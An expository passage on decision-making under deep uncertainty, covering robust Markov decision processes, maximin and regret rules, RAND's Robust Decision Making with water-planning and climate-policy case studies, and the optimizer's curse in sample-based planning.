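Planning researchers usually describe a problem with many steps as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It then moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and collects a reward r. If the probabilities are known, the value v(s) of a state follows from the values of the states that may come next:

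v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′) · [r + γ · v(s′)]

where the sum runs over all the possible next states, and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. This is the Bellman equation. A computer can solve it by starting with any guess for the values and applying the right-hand side again and again, since each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ.

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the probabilities belong to some set. In the basic version there is a separate set for each state and action, and the equation becomes

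v(s) = max over a of (min over P in the set for s and a of Σ P(s′) · [r + γ · v(s′)])

Suppose a move succeeds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, success is worth 10, and failure is worth 0. An ordinary planner might use 0.8 and value the move at 8, while a robust planner uses the lowest probability, 0.7, and values it at 7. The robust planner then uses this lower value to calculate the values of all the states from which the agent could reach the current one. Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973 and credits its modern form to 2005 papers by Garud Iyengar and by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

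The extra minimisation is often easy to compute, but until recently researchers knew less about how the total computation grows with the size of the problem. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) answers this for sets in which each probability may differ from its estimate by up to a fixed amount. It analyses policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. For a fixed γ, the number of arithmetic steps is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, regardless of how large or precise the numbers in the problem are. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and Chatterjee, 2026) extends the result to sets that limit the total deviation instead, and proves that some sets based on other distances are hard to handle even when the agent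 has no choices to make.

### Why independent worst cases can be too cautious

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst probabilities for each state separately, even where the same unknown quantity affects several states. Researchers call a set of possible probabilities "rectangular" if it allows this, because the values for different states combine freely, like the coordinates of points in a rectangle.

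Suppose someone has to take a parcel west across a lake by boat and then return. On each crossing the wind comes from the west with probability p and otherwise from the east, and a headwind adds an hour. All that is known about p is that it is between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected delay is p hours on the way out and 1 − p hours on the way back, so the total is one hour whatever p is. A robust planner that assumes the worst case for each crossing independently uses p = 0.8 for the way out and p = 0.2 for the return, and gets an expected delay of 1.6 hours. If the round trip by road takes 1.4 hours longer than the boat in calm weather, the planner will choose the road, although the boat is faster on average for every possible value of p.

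Estimation errors add up in a similar way. Suppose a plan's return is the sum of 100 quantities, each estimated independently with a standard error of 1. The standard error of the sum is √100 = 10, so a pessimistic planner might allow for a shortfall of two standard errors, or 20. If it instead set each quantity two standard errors below its estimate, it would allow for a shortfall of 200.

Applying CVaR at every step has the same effect. Grand-Clément shows that this is equivalent to a robust Markov decision process with independent worst cases, and warns that the result may differ from the CVaR of the total return. For example, if ten tosses of a fair coin pay 1 for each head, the average total over the worst half of outcomes is about 3.8. But the worst half of outcomes for a single toss pays 0, so a planner that applies CVaR toss by toss values the whole game at 0, as if every toss were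 certain to be tails.

The choice also depends on whether the worst case can differ between actions. In a short version of one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent has two levers and ten pulls. One lever gives a reward of 1 on every pull and the other never gives any, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

- If the planner finds the worst case for each lever separately, it assumes that neither pays and values the game at 0.
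- If the two levers share one worst case, but that may change from pull to pull, the best the agent can do is to pull at random, which is worth 5.
- If the working lever stays the same, the agent can pull one at random, see what happens, and choose correctly from then on. This is worth 9.5.

According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), assuming a separate worst case for every state and action can produce overly conservative policies, so researchers turned to weaker assumptions, such as one worst case shared by all the actions in a state.

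Planners keep assuming independent states mainly because the problem is hard to solve otherwise. For general sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Grand-Clément proves this by showing that a fast method could also quickly decide whether a network has a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is a famously hard problem. Grand-Clément also proves that, among convex sets, only those with independent states guarantee that, whatever the rewards, a single policy is optimal for every probability distribution over the starting state.

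Some special cases are less cautious and still solvable. In a model called "lightning does not strike twice", the probabilities equal their estimates except on at most k occasions, when they take their worst values. The planner can use a Bellman equation as before if it includes the number of exceptions so far in the state. If the boat's planner estimates p at 0.5 and allows one exception, the worst expected delay is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 hours, so the boat is better than the road. However, the agent has to know how many exceptions have already happened, and in practice it sees where it ended up, which may not reveal what the probabilities were.

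Another option is to set one overall limit on the deviations at all states, so that a large deviation at one state leaves less room for deviations at the others. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives this as an example of a non-rectangular set, and notes that its performance analysis may need an extra factor to cover such sets, depending on how far they are from the closest rectangular one.

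### Unlikely disasters

The best-known attack on maximin is the economist John Harsanyi's review of John Rawls's theory of justice, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Harsanyi imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of the first job is being poor and bored, and the worst outcome of the second is dying in a plane crash. Maximin therefore favours the New York job however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be, and the same reasoning implies that nobody should ever cross a street.

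The farmer can run into this problem by adding a fourth kind of year, in which every crop fails. In that year she loses whatever she spent on planting and has to buy all her cattle feed for $98,000. The high-year plan, which had the lowest worst case of the five, now has the highest because it is the cheapest to plant. If she can also leave the land empty, maximin selects that option, and she loses $98,000 every year. These results don't depend on the probability of a total crop failure.

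A defender of maximin can reply that the rule is meant for cases without statistics, and that there are excellent statistics on plane crashes. This answers Harsanyi's example but doesn't help the farmer much, because she may have no figures for total crop failure and still be sure that it is rare. CVaR handles her case better because it limits the weight of a rare outcome. If a year of total crop failure has a probability of 0.001, its weight in the average of the worst two thirds is at most 0.0015. Distributionally robust rules can also limit this weight, as long as the set excludes distributions that make the failure likely.

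Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but argues that it does so only when maximising expected utility would have done about as well. The farmer with the $58,000 debt is one such case.

### Regret and the list of options

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others ranks first. This example has two scenarios and, at first, two options, A and B.

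| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 10 | – | 8 |

Without C, the rule picks A. Adding C raises the best possible result in the second scenario from 7 to 10. This doubles A's largest regret, so the rule picks B instead, even though A and B haven't changed and C ranks last.

The farmer's choice can switch in the same way. With the four kinds of year and the five plans, the compromise still has the lowest maximum regret, $8,610. If she adds the option of planting nothing, each plan's regret in a failed year becomes its entire planting cost, and the high-year plan now has the lowest maximum regret, $107,833. Planting nothing has a maximum regret of $265,667, so she would never choose it.

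One reply is that regret is supposed to depend on what was possible. Someone who gets 4 has missed more if they could have had 10 than if they could have had only 7. This reply is more convincing when facts determine the options, as the size of the farm does for the farmer. When people decide which options to list, an adviser who prefers B can get it chosen by proposing C. Maximin, CVaR and maxmin expected utility don't have this weakness, because they score each action independently of the others.

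### How large the set should be

All the rules that use a worst case over probabilities require someone to choose which probabilities to include. A set that is too small gives little protection, while too large a set turns the rule back into maximin. Choosing the set may seem only to replace a guess about the probabilities with a guess about which ones to include.

Often a rough guess is enough, though. The farmer should choose the average-year plan whether she lets 5% or 50% of the probability move, so she doesn't need an exact figure within that range. She does need to decide whether she trusts her probabilities to within about 4.5 percentage points, because if she does, she should choose the highest-mean plan instead.

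Data can also guide the choice of which set of models to consider. Suppose a statistical method produces sets that contain the true model 95% of the time. When the set contains the true model, the chosen policy's true expected return is at least its worst-case value over the set. The worst-case value is therefore a lower bound that holds at least 95% of the time. A larger set makes the bound more likely to hold but also lowers it.

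As data accumulate, the set can shrink towards the observed frequencies, and the robust choice approaches the one that maximises the expected value. This may take a very large amount of data when many quantities are uncertain. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) shows how to shrink the set faster when the quantities fall into independent groups, by building a smaller set for each group and combining them. The statistical guarantee still assumes that future data will come from the same source as past data. If the climate is changing, a farmer with fifty years of harvest records may have a small set that no longer contains the true probabilities.

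## Robust decision making when probabilities cannot be given

In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in a fast-growing part of Southern California, had to plan as far ahead as 2030. Its problem was less well defined than that of the farmer, who can at least list three kinds of year. The agency did not know how the climate would change, what imported water would cost or whether its own projects would work. Nobody could give these futures credible probabilities, or say how large a set of probabilities would be large enough.

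Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a method for choosing an action when probabilities cannot be given. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed it at RAND, where analysts had long argued about how to use models that nobody trusted to make predictions. When a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the builders of its combat simulations to predict the war. The builders declined, saying their models were for insight. RDM uses such models for a more specific purpose, to find the futures in which a proposed plan would fail.

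### From one plan to a better one

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe how RAND helped the water agency to revise its plan.

1. Propose a strategy. The agency already had its 2005 plan, which aimed to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%. The plan took no account of climate change.
2. Run the model over many futures. RAND simulated the plan in 200 cases, each with different assumptions about the climate, costs and the success of the agency's projects.
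3. Find the conditions under which the strategy fails. The agency counted a case as a failure if the plan and any shortages together cost at least 20% more than its best estimate. This happened in about 120 cases. The main cause was a combination of three conditions: at least 10% less precipitation, at least 3% less water seeping into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imports than the agency expected. Any one of them alone did little harm.
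4. Revise the strategy. In an adaptive version of the plan, the agency would take the same first steps but compare projected supply and demand every five years, and act if the gap grew too large. This version failed in about 30 cases.
5. Show the trade-offs. Making every improvement at once would have prevented almost all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose the adaptive plan with some extra recycling and storage for dry years, which failed in 25 cases.

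Most of the improvement came from replacing a fixed list of actions with a policy. The extra recycling and storage prevented only about five more failures.

Analysts can also use a computer to propose the revisions. In a study of the Colorado River basin for the Bureau of Reclamation, analysts found the best set of projects for each of many futures. They then designed strategies that begin with the projects that were best in most futures and add others as conditions require. Searching for the best plan in each future separately can miss the plan that does best overall, as it would for the farmer, so the strategies still need testing across all the futures.

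### How scenario discovery works

The third step is difficult when many quantities are uncertain, because the failures may have no obvious pattern. Scenario discovery is a computer search for a simple description of most of the failures. One common algorithm starts with a box that contains every simulated future. It repeatedly trims a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the futures that remain. The final box is a short list of conditions, such as high population growth combined with expensive water-saving technology.

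*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a study of Southern California's water supply with 16 uncertain quantities, 24 strategies and 500 simulated futures. The study counted the main plan as a failure wherever its regret exceeded a chosen limit. It then searched for the conditions under which the plan failed and found two sets of them, which together used only three of the 16 quantities. In the first, called "Soft Landing", the plan builds too much supply, and in the second, "Rapid Growth", it builds too little.

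Coverage and density measure how good such boxes are. Coverage is the share of all failures that the boxes contain, which was 75% here. Density is the share of futures in a box in which the plan fails, 63% for Soft Landing and 61% for Rapid Growth. If the plan had failed in 100 of the 500 futures, the boxes would have contained 75 of those failures and about 46 successes.

Smaller boxes usually have higher density but lower coverage, and more boxes are harder to remember. Helgeson explains that analysts accept these errors so that decision-makers can understand the result. But the names can mislead, because someone who hears that the plan fails under Rapid Growth may not realise that it succeeds in 39% of those futures.

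### A carbon tax, a subsidy or both

In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should reduce greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, or both. Economists generally recommend a price on carbon. The benefit of adding a subsidy depends partly on whether producers avoid a new technology because too few others have tried it, and nobody knew how strong that effect was.

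Robalino and Lempert's model simulates many producers choosing among energy technologies with high, medium or low emissions. The producers have incomplete information and learn from others who have already switched. A technology may also become cheaper as more producers adopt it. The researchers gave each of the model's 30 uncertain quantities a plausible range. They kept only combinations of values that reproduced the economic and energy history of 1950 to 2000, and used a search algorithm to make the set as varied as possible. The resulting 1,611 combinations all fitted the past, but their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

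Both policies were adaptive. The tax rose each year but returned to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended permanently once the technology had enough market share, or if its share was still too small after a set number of years. Each option was scored by its regret, measured in global economic output. Doing nothing and using only the subsidy both did consistently worse than using only the tax or combining the two.

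Five of the 30 quantities mattered most:

- how fast costs fall as more producers adopt a technology
- how fast producers learn from each other
- how much they dislike risk
- how they weigh price against performance
- how much damage climate change does.

The tax alone did best when climate damage was low or producers adopted new technology readily. In most other cases the combination did better.

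Robalino and Lempert then mapped how likely these conditions would have to be for each policy to be the better choice. As a simplified example, suppose that if producers adopt readily, the combination has a regret of 1 and the tax alone has none. If they hold back, the tax alone has a regret of 4 and the combination has none. With a probability p that producers hold back, the expected regrets are 1 − p for the combination and 4p for the tax alone, so the combination is better when p is above 0.2. In the actual map, too, the combination's advantage where it was better was larger than its disadvantage elsewhere, which was small. It was the better choice whenever the probabilities of slow adoption and of high climate damage were both moderate or large.

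Ranking policies by expected regret gives the same order as ranking them by expected value, because regret compares every policy in a given future with the same best result. Unlike in an ordinary expected-value analysis, people don't have to agree on p first. In the simplified example, someone who puts p at 0.3 and someone who puts it at 0.9 can both support the combination.

As a last check, a search algorithm looked for counterexamples among the quantities the comparison had left out. It ran for most of the time the paper took to write and found none. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still uses the choice between carbon taxes and technology subsidies to demonstrate RDM.

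### What robustness costs

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, used a simulated lake to study the trade-off between expected value and protection against disaster. If pollution exceeds an unknown threshold, the lake abruptly becomes eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients and choked with algae). They compared maximising expected utility with a precautionary approach and three versions of robustness. The robust strategies were preferable when the probabilities of a catastrophe were deeply uncertain and the list of options was rich enough to include a robust one.

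A hypothetical lake shows why both conditions matter. A town gains 1 for every tonne of waste it releases into the lake and loses 500 if the lake turns. Releasing 80 tonnes is safe. Releasing 100 tonnes turns the lake with probability p, which the town's experts put at 0.03, so its expected value is 100 − 500p = 85, compared with 80 for the safe release. By releasing 80 tonnes, the town gives up 5 in expectation and improves its worst outcome from −400 to 80. If the experts are wrong and p is 0.1, releasing 100 tonnes has an expected value of only 50. But if the only alternative were to release nothing, the town would give up 85 in expectation by choosing it under the experts' estimate, and releasing 100 tonnes would have the higher expected value for any p below 0.2.

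McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, measured the same trade-off for global emissions. They used DICE, a well-known model of the climate and the economy, and added the risk that warming shuts down a major system of Atlantic currents. Four uncertain quantities gave them 11 × 11 × 11 × 2 = 2,662 equally likely futures. They looked for the policy with the highest value of

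β · (mean utility) + (1 − β) · (mean utility of the worst 1% of futures)

where β, between 0 and 1, expresses confidence in the probabilities. With β = 1 this is ordinary expected utility. With β = 0 it is CVaR with λ = 0.01, so only the worst 27 or so futures count.

On the utility scale, 0 and 100 are the worst and best results if the world does nothing about emissions. As β varies, mean utility stays between 86 and 89, while the mean over the worst 1% of futures varies between 45 and 65. Even the most cautious policy therefore loses less than 3 points on average, and its gain in the worst futures is several times larger. Near the cautious end of the range, however, a small further improvement in the worst futures requires a large loss of expected utility.

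The policy that maximises expected utility cuts emissions by about 15% in 2015 and 40% in 2100, while the most cautious policy cuts them by more than 20% and about 80% in the same years. A policy between these two gains the most from new information. If scientists found out in 2075 whether the currents are sensitive to warming, the intermediate policy would change noticeably. The expected-utility policy would hardly change because it gives the currents little weight, and the most cautious one would hardly change because it makes deep cuts whatever happens to them.

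This study doesn't do without probabilities. It starts from a single best-estimate distribution, and β only says how far to trust it.

### Framing a decision or making one

Decision theory usually begins with a finished table of actions and scenarios. Helgeson argues that methods like robust decision making (RDM) are useful mainly because they help people draw up that table. Scenario discovery identifies the scenarios that form the columns, and the revised strategies are added as new rows.

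One of Helgeson's examples is a study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The goal was for the reservoirs to have at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any year. The researchers first worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss this goal, which divided all possible climates into two scenarios, "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then only had to judge how likely each scenario was, which is easier than giving probabilities for every detail of the weather. The drawback is that "too dry" includes both climates in which the reservoirs are 90% reliable and climates in which they are 30% reliable.

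A table made this way also favours the plan the analysts started with. The line between "too dry" and "wet enough" shows where the existing reservoirs fail, but an enlarged system would fail at a different point. Defenders of RDM reply that analysts repeat the exercise with other plans, so decision-makers see the problem from several sides. Helgeson notes that this fits badly with decision theorists' common view that deliberation should settle on one final description of the problem before anyone chooses.

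RDM's developers sometimes describe it as only a way of framing decisions, in which case it doesn't need a rule for making them. But as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, they also recommend robustness and "satisficing", which means settling for what is good enough, as criteria for choosing under deep uncertainty. This recommendation needs a defence because it is a claim about what people should choose.

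### Whether counting brings back equal probabilities

Under the rule that Mogensen and Thorstad call robust satisficing, a decision maker chooses the strategy that is good enough in the widest range of futures, or under the widest range of probabilities. The rule developed from the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Under Starr's criterion, the decision maker gives equal weight to every possible way of assigning probabilities to the scenarios and chooses the action that has the highest expected value under the largest share of these assignments.

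The village fair illustrates both rules. The open field scores 100 in sun, 30 in showers and 0 in a storm. The marquee scores 70, 60 and 10, and the hall scores 40 in all three. The table shows the share of all possible probability assignments under which each site passes a test.

| Test | Open field | Marquee | Village hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value (Starr's rule) | 35% | 37% | 28% |
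| Expected value of at least 40 | 51% | 70% | 100% |
| Expected value of at least 50 | 36% | 47% | 0% |
| Expected value of at least 60 | 23% | 17% | 0% |

Such rules are appealing partly because they take every probability assignment into account. Maxmin expected utility, by contrast, would choose the hall because of one assignment, in which a storm is certain. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the assignments to members of a committee, and object that rules like maxmin let the most extreme member decide.

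However, these shares are meaningful only if the organiser can measure how large a group of assignments is. Suppose all the assignments are equally likely to be correct. Then the average probability of each kind of weather is 1/3. Savage argued that someone who is unsure which assignment is correct should believe this average. The organiser would then have ordinary probabilities and could choose the marquee because it has the highest expected value, 46.7, against 43.3 for the field and 40 for the hall. But the organiser used RDM because nobody could justify a single set of probabilities, and equal probabilities are no easier to justify than others.

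Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply. The objection assumes one assignment is correct and the organiser doesn't know which. Some philosophers, such as James Joyce, think vague evidence calls for vague opinions, so there may be no single correct assignment. In that case, a share of 47% measures how much of the committee approves and is not a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing this is, partly because writers on RDM often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests correct ones exist.

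The reply doesn't work for counts of futures, because exactly one future will happen. If the water agency prefers a plan that fails in 25 of 200 cases to one that fails in 30 simply because 25 is smaller, it is choosing as if all the cases were equally likely. Defenders can say that the count is only a summary, and that the agency should also look at which cases failed and how plausible they are. This is a good answer, but it leaves the final choice to judgement.

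### Why settle for good enough?

Robustness doesn't require a standard of "good enough". Starr's rule, for example, counts the probability assignments under which an action is the best. Writers on RDM who use a "good enough" standard sometimes cite the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people save effort by searching only until they find an acceptable option. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this argument can't justify the standard when all the strategies have already been identified.

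They offer a different justification, from voting theory. Starr's rule counts each probability assignment as a vote for the action that is best under it, while robust satisficing counts it as a vote for every action that is acceptable under it, as in approval voting. The advantage of approval voting is that similar options don't take votes from each other.

Suppose the fair's organiser can also choose a second marquee, which scores 72 in sun, 58 in showers and 10 in a storm. It is the best site under only 4% of the probability assignments, but the first marquee was previously the best under nearly all of these, so its share falls to 33.6%. Under Starr's rule, the organiser now chooses the open field, which has 34.4%. If the organiser instead requires an expected value of at least 50, the first marquee still meets the requirement under 47% of the assignments, the second under 46% and the field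 still under 36%, so the organiser still chooses the first marquee.

Unless the standard for "good enough" is fixed, adding a new option can change which of the old ones pass. RDM studies usually define "good enough" as low regret, which isn't a fixed standard because it depends on the best available option. Lempert, Popper and Bankes prefer regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards for having missed a better alternative. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is more important that the result doesn't depend on how someone divides up the options. They add that an outcome can be catastrophic without being much worse than the best available one. The Earth becoming uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could still have prevented it.

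The choice of a fixed standard may decide the result, though. In the table, the hall wins with a standard of 40, the marquee with 50 and the field with 60. Sometimes there is a natural standard to use, such as a legal limit or the income a farmer needs to repay a loan. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite but still worse than some other voting system that needs no standard.

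### Which futures, and which measure

The count of failures also depends on which futures the analysts simulate. Suppose plan A fails in 20% of wet futures and 60% of dry ones, while plan B fails in 40% of wet futures and 44% of dry ones. In a sample of 100 wet and 100 dry futures, A fails 80 times and B fails 84 times. In a sample of 50 wet and 150 dry futures, A fails 100 times and B fails 86 times. Robalino and Lempert made their sample as varied as possible, which helps to find failures but gives little reason to weight each future equally.

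A related problem with rules that use only the worst future is that the worst case can depend on the size of the sample. When McInerney and colleagues sampled more values of the uncertain quantities, the most extreme values became more extreme, with no upper limit. This is partly why they used the average of the worst 1%, which stabilizes as the sample grows.

The measure of success also matters, especially when there are several goals. Many-objective versions of RDM keep the goals separate and look for strategies that no other strategy beats on all of them. Helgeson describes a study of four reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, which have to generate electricity, supply water to farms and protect Hanoi from floods. In one version of the problem, the researchers judged each way of running the reservoirs by its tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulations. Slightly different versions produced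 very different lists of the best strategies.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared three ways of finding candidate strategies for a simulated lake. The first and simplest searches for strategies that do well in one reference scenario and tests their robustness afterwards. The second repeats the search in several scenarios where the first candidates did badly. The third searches directly for strategies that are robust across a whole set of scenarios. The greater the role of robustness in the search, the more robust the strategies were in the final test, and the worse they did in the individual reference scenarios. Strategies that adapted over time were more robust, but making them robust reduced their performance in the reference scenarios by at least as much. Bartholomew and Kwakkel considered the second method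 a practical compromise, partly because it needs only a reasonable amount of computing.

Info-gap theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, instead measures a plan's robustness by how wrong a best estimate could be before the plan's result became unacceptable. In the invented lake, the experts' estimate of p is 0.03. If the town needs an expected value of at least 60, it can release 100 tonnes as long as p is no higher than 0.08, so the plan tolerates an error of 0.05. Releasing 80 tonnes meets the requirement whatever p is. The weakness of this measure is that the initial estimate may be far from the truth.

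### Evidence from real decisions

Lempert and colleagues report that RDM helped the water agency win support for its new plan, even from people who doubted climate change. Their other example is the 2007 debate in the US Congress over whether to renew a law under which the government covered part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

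RAND varied 17 quantities over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the probability of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay. The law, which Congress went on to renew, saved taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions about both. The two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation for uninsured losses.

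In this case RDM exposed an assumption that largely determined the official estimates. It is harder to tell whether RDM led to a better decision, because Congress might have renewed the law anyway. Both accounts also come from RAND, which developed the method. Bartholomew and Kwakkel's comparison is more systematic, but they tested strategies only inside a model.

Mogensen and Thorstad note that published evaluations of RDM's tools examine how people use and perceive them, not how the decisions turn out in the long run. They conclude that, for now, the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on argument. Waiting for results may not settle the matter, because only one future will actually happen. The water agency's plan runs to 2030, and if the years until then are wet, the agency will learn little about how the plan would have performed in a drought.

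## Why the highest-scoring option tends to disappoint

The water agency will see only one future, but an organisation that makes hundreds of decisions can compare the estimated value of each option it chose with the actual result. On average, the results will be worse than the estimates, even if the estimates across all the options, chosen or not, were neither too high nor too low on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and picking the highest estimate selects for both. Thaler (1988) discusses the related winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

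An error here is the difference between an option's estimated value and its true value, which is the expected value analysts would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. Good or bad luck after the decision is separate and averages out over many decisions.

### The proof

Let Vᵢ be the estimate for option i and μᵢ its true value. The estimates are unbiased, so the average of Vᵢ is μᵢ. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Then Vₖ ≥ Vₘ and μₖ ≤ μₘ, so

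Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₘ − μₘ

The right side averages zero because m is always the same option and its estimate is unbiased. The left side is the disappointment, so the average disappointment can't be below zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post with a version of this proof, adds that the average is zero only if the estimates always lead to the best option.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of 0. The errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. All three estimates are negative only one time in eight, so the highest is usually positive. On average it is 0.85, and this average rises with the number of options.

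| Number of options, all worth 0 | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Any one option has about a 1 in 740 chance of an error above 3. But among 1,000 options, there is a 74% chance of at least one such error, and the option that has it will probably score highest.

The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to score highest. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake in their simulation made the disappointment look too small. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right figures.

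| Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment | Figure in the 2006 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) splits disappointment into two parts: the regret from not choosing the best option, and the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the best option's true value. With Δ = 1, these average about 0.32 and 0.22. When all three options are worth 0, there is no regret because no other choice would have been better, but the decision-maker still expects 0.85 too much.

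### Shared errors and repeated choices

Errors that affect all the options equally do less harm. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If the two errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so there is no bias. This is another reason to simulate every action under the same scenarios, as in the umbrella table. If a sample has too many sunny days, the estimates will be too high for all the actions that do well in the sun.

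Averaging over many choices doesn't remove the bias. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, considers a decision tree in which chance determines the situation and the agent then picks whichever of two options has the higher estimated value. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations, the two options are equally good in each, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1. The estimated value of the whole tree will be about 0.56 too high. Random errors mostly cancel out across the situations, but the bias remains because picking the higher estimate leads to an overestimate on average in every situation.

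The overestimates can also build up over a long horizon. Q-learning, a standard method for learning the values of actions from experience, updates each value using the highest estimated value at the next step. That estimate tends to be too high, and the error passes back to earlier steps. Hado van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates learned from different data, and uses one to pick the next action and the other to value it.

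### How a noisy estimate beats a better option

So far all the estimates have been equally reliable. When they aren't, picking the highest one favours the least reliable. A comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. When the commenter generated the labels at random, the highest was 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have taken 45 coins instead of 50. At least one of the nine labels will be above 50 about 94% of the time.

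*The best cause will disappoint you*, a post by the blogger titotal, describes a larger simulation of this kind, a toy model of a charity evaluator. It compares 30 charities whose true effects, in lives saved per million dollars, vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 100. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 for half of the charities and 200 for the other half. In 10,000 runs, a charity from the half with larger errors had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Yet a donor who chose the highest estimate from the other half would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest overall. The two halves were equally good on average, but the estimates with smaller errors were much better at identifying good charities.

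### Plans that look best on their own sample

The curse also affects a planner that optimises against simulated futures. In sample average approximation, the planner draws N scenarios at random and chooses the plan with the highest average score over them. This average is unbiased for any plan chosen in advance, but the highest average in the sample tends to be too high, for much the same reason that a clairvoyant planner's score is.

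Bayraksan and Morton (2009), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling*, attribute the disappointment to the planner knowing which scenarios will be used to score the plan and fitting the plan to them.

The farmer's problem shows how large the effect can be. Suppose she doesn't know that low, average and high years are equally likely, so she draws N past years at random and finds the best plan for those years. The table gives the results in dollars, averaged over all the samples she might draw.

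| Years in the sample | Profit on the sample | True expected profit of the same plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115,406 | 100,508 | 14,898 |
| 2 | 112,596 | 105,445 | 7,151 |
| 3 | 111,076 | 107,149 | 3,927 |

With one year in the sample, she plans as if she knew the weather, so her profit on the sample averages $115,406, the same as with perfect foresight. As the sample grows, the average profit on the sample falls, the true expected profit of her plan rises, and both approach the $108,390 of the best plan.

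Bayraksan and Morton report that the average bias never grows as the sample gets larger, but it can shrink as slowly as 1/√N, the same rate as ordinary sampling error. This can happen when several plans are equally good. In a version of their example, an investor can bet up to 1 unit for or against a quantity that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so every bet gains 0 on average. After studying N samples, the investor will bet the full unit on whichever side did better in them and expect to gain about 0.8/√N, which is 0.08 with 100 samples and 0.04 with 400.

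A small sample can also lead to the wrong choice every time. In *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, Kleywegt and Shapiro construct a problem with one rare scenario. The gains below illustrate it with ordinary numbers.

| | Usual scenario (1,000 in 1,001) | Rare scenario (1 in 1,001) | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2,000 | about −1 |
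| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −2 | 1,000 | about −1 |

B is the best option, but a planner with 100 sampled scenarios never chooses it. About 90% of the time, the sample doesn't include the rare scenario and A looks best. Otherwise, C averages at least 8 and looks best. The planner can choose B only with more than 500 scenarios.

### Checking the plan on new scenarios

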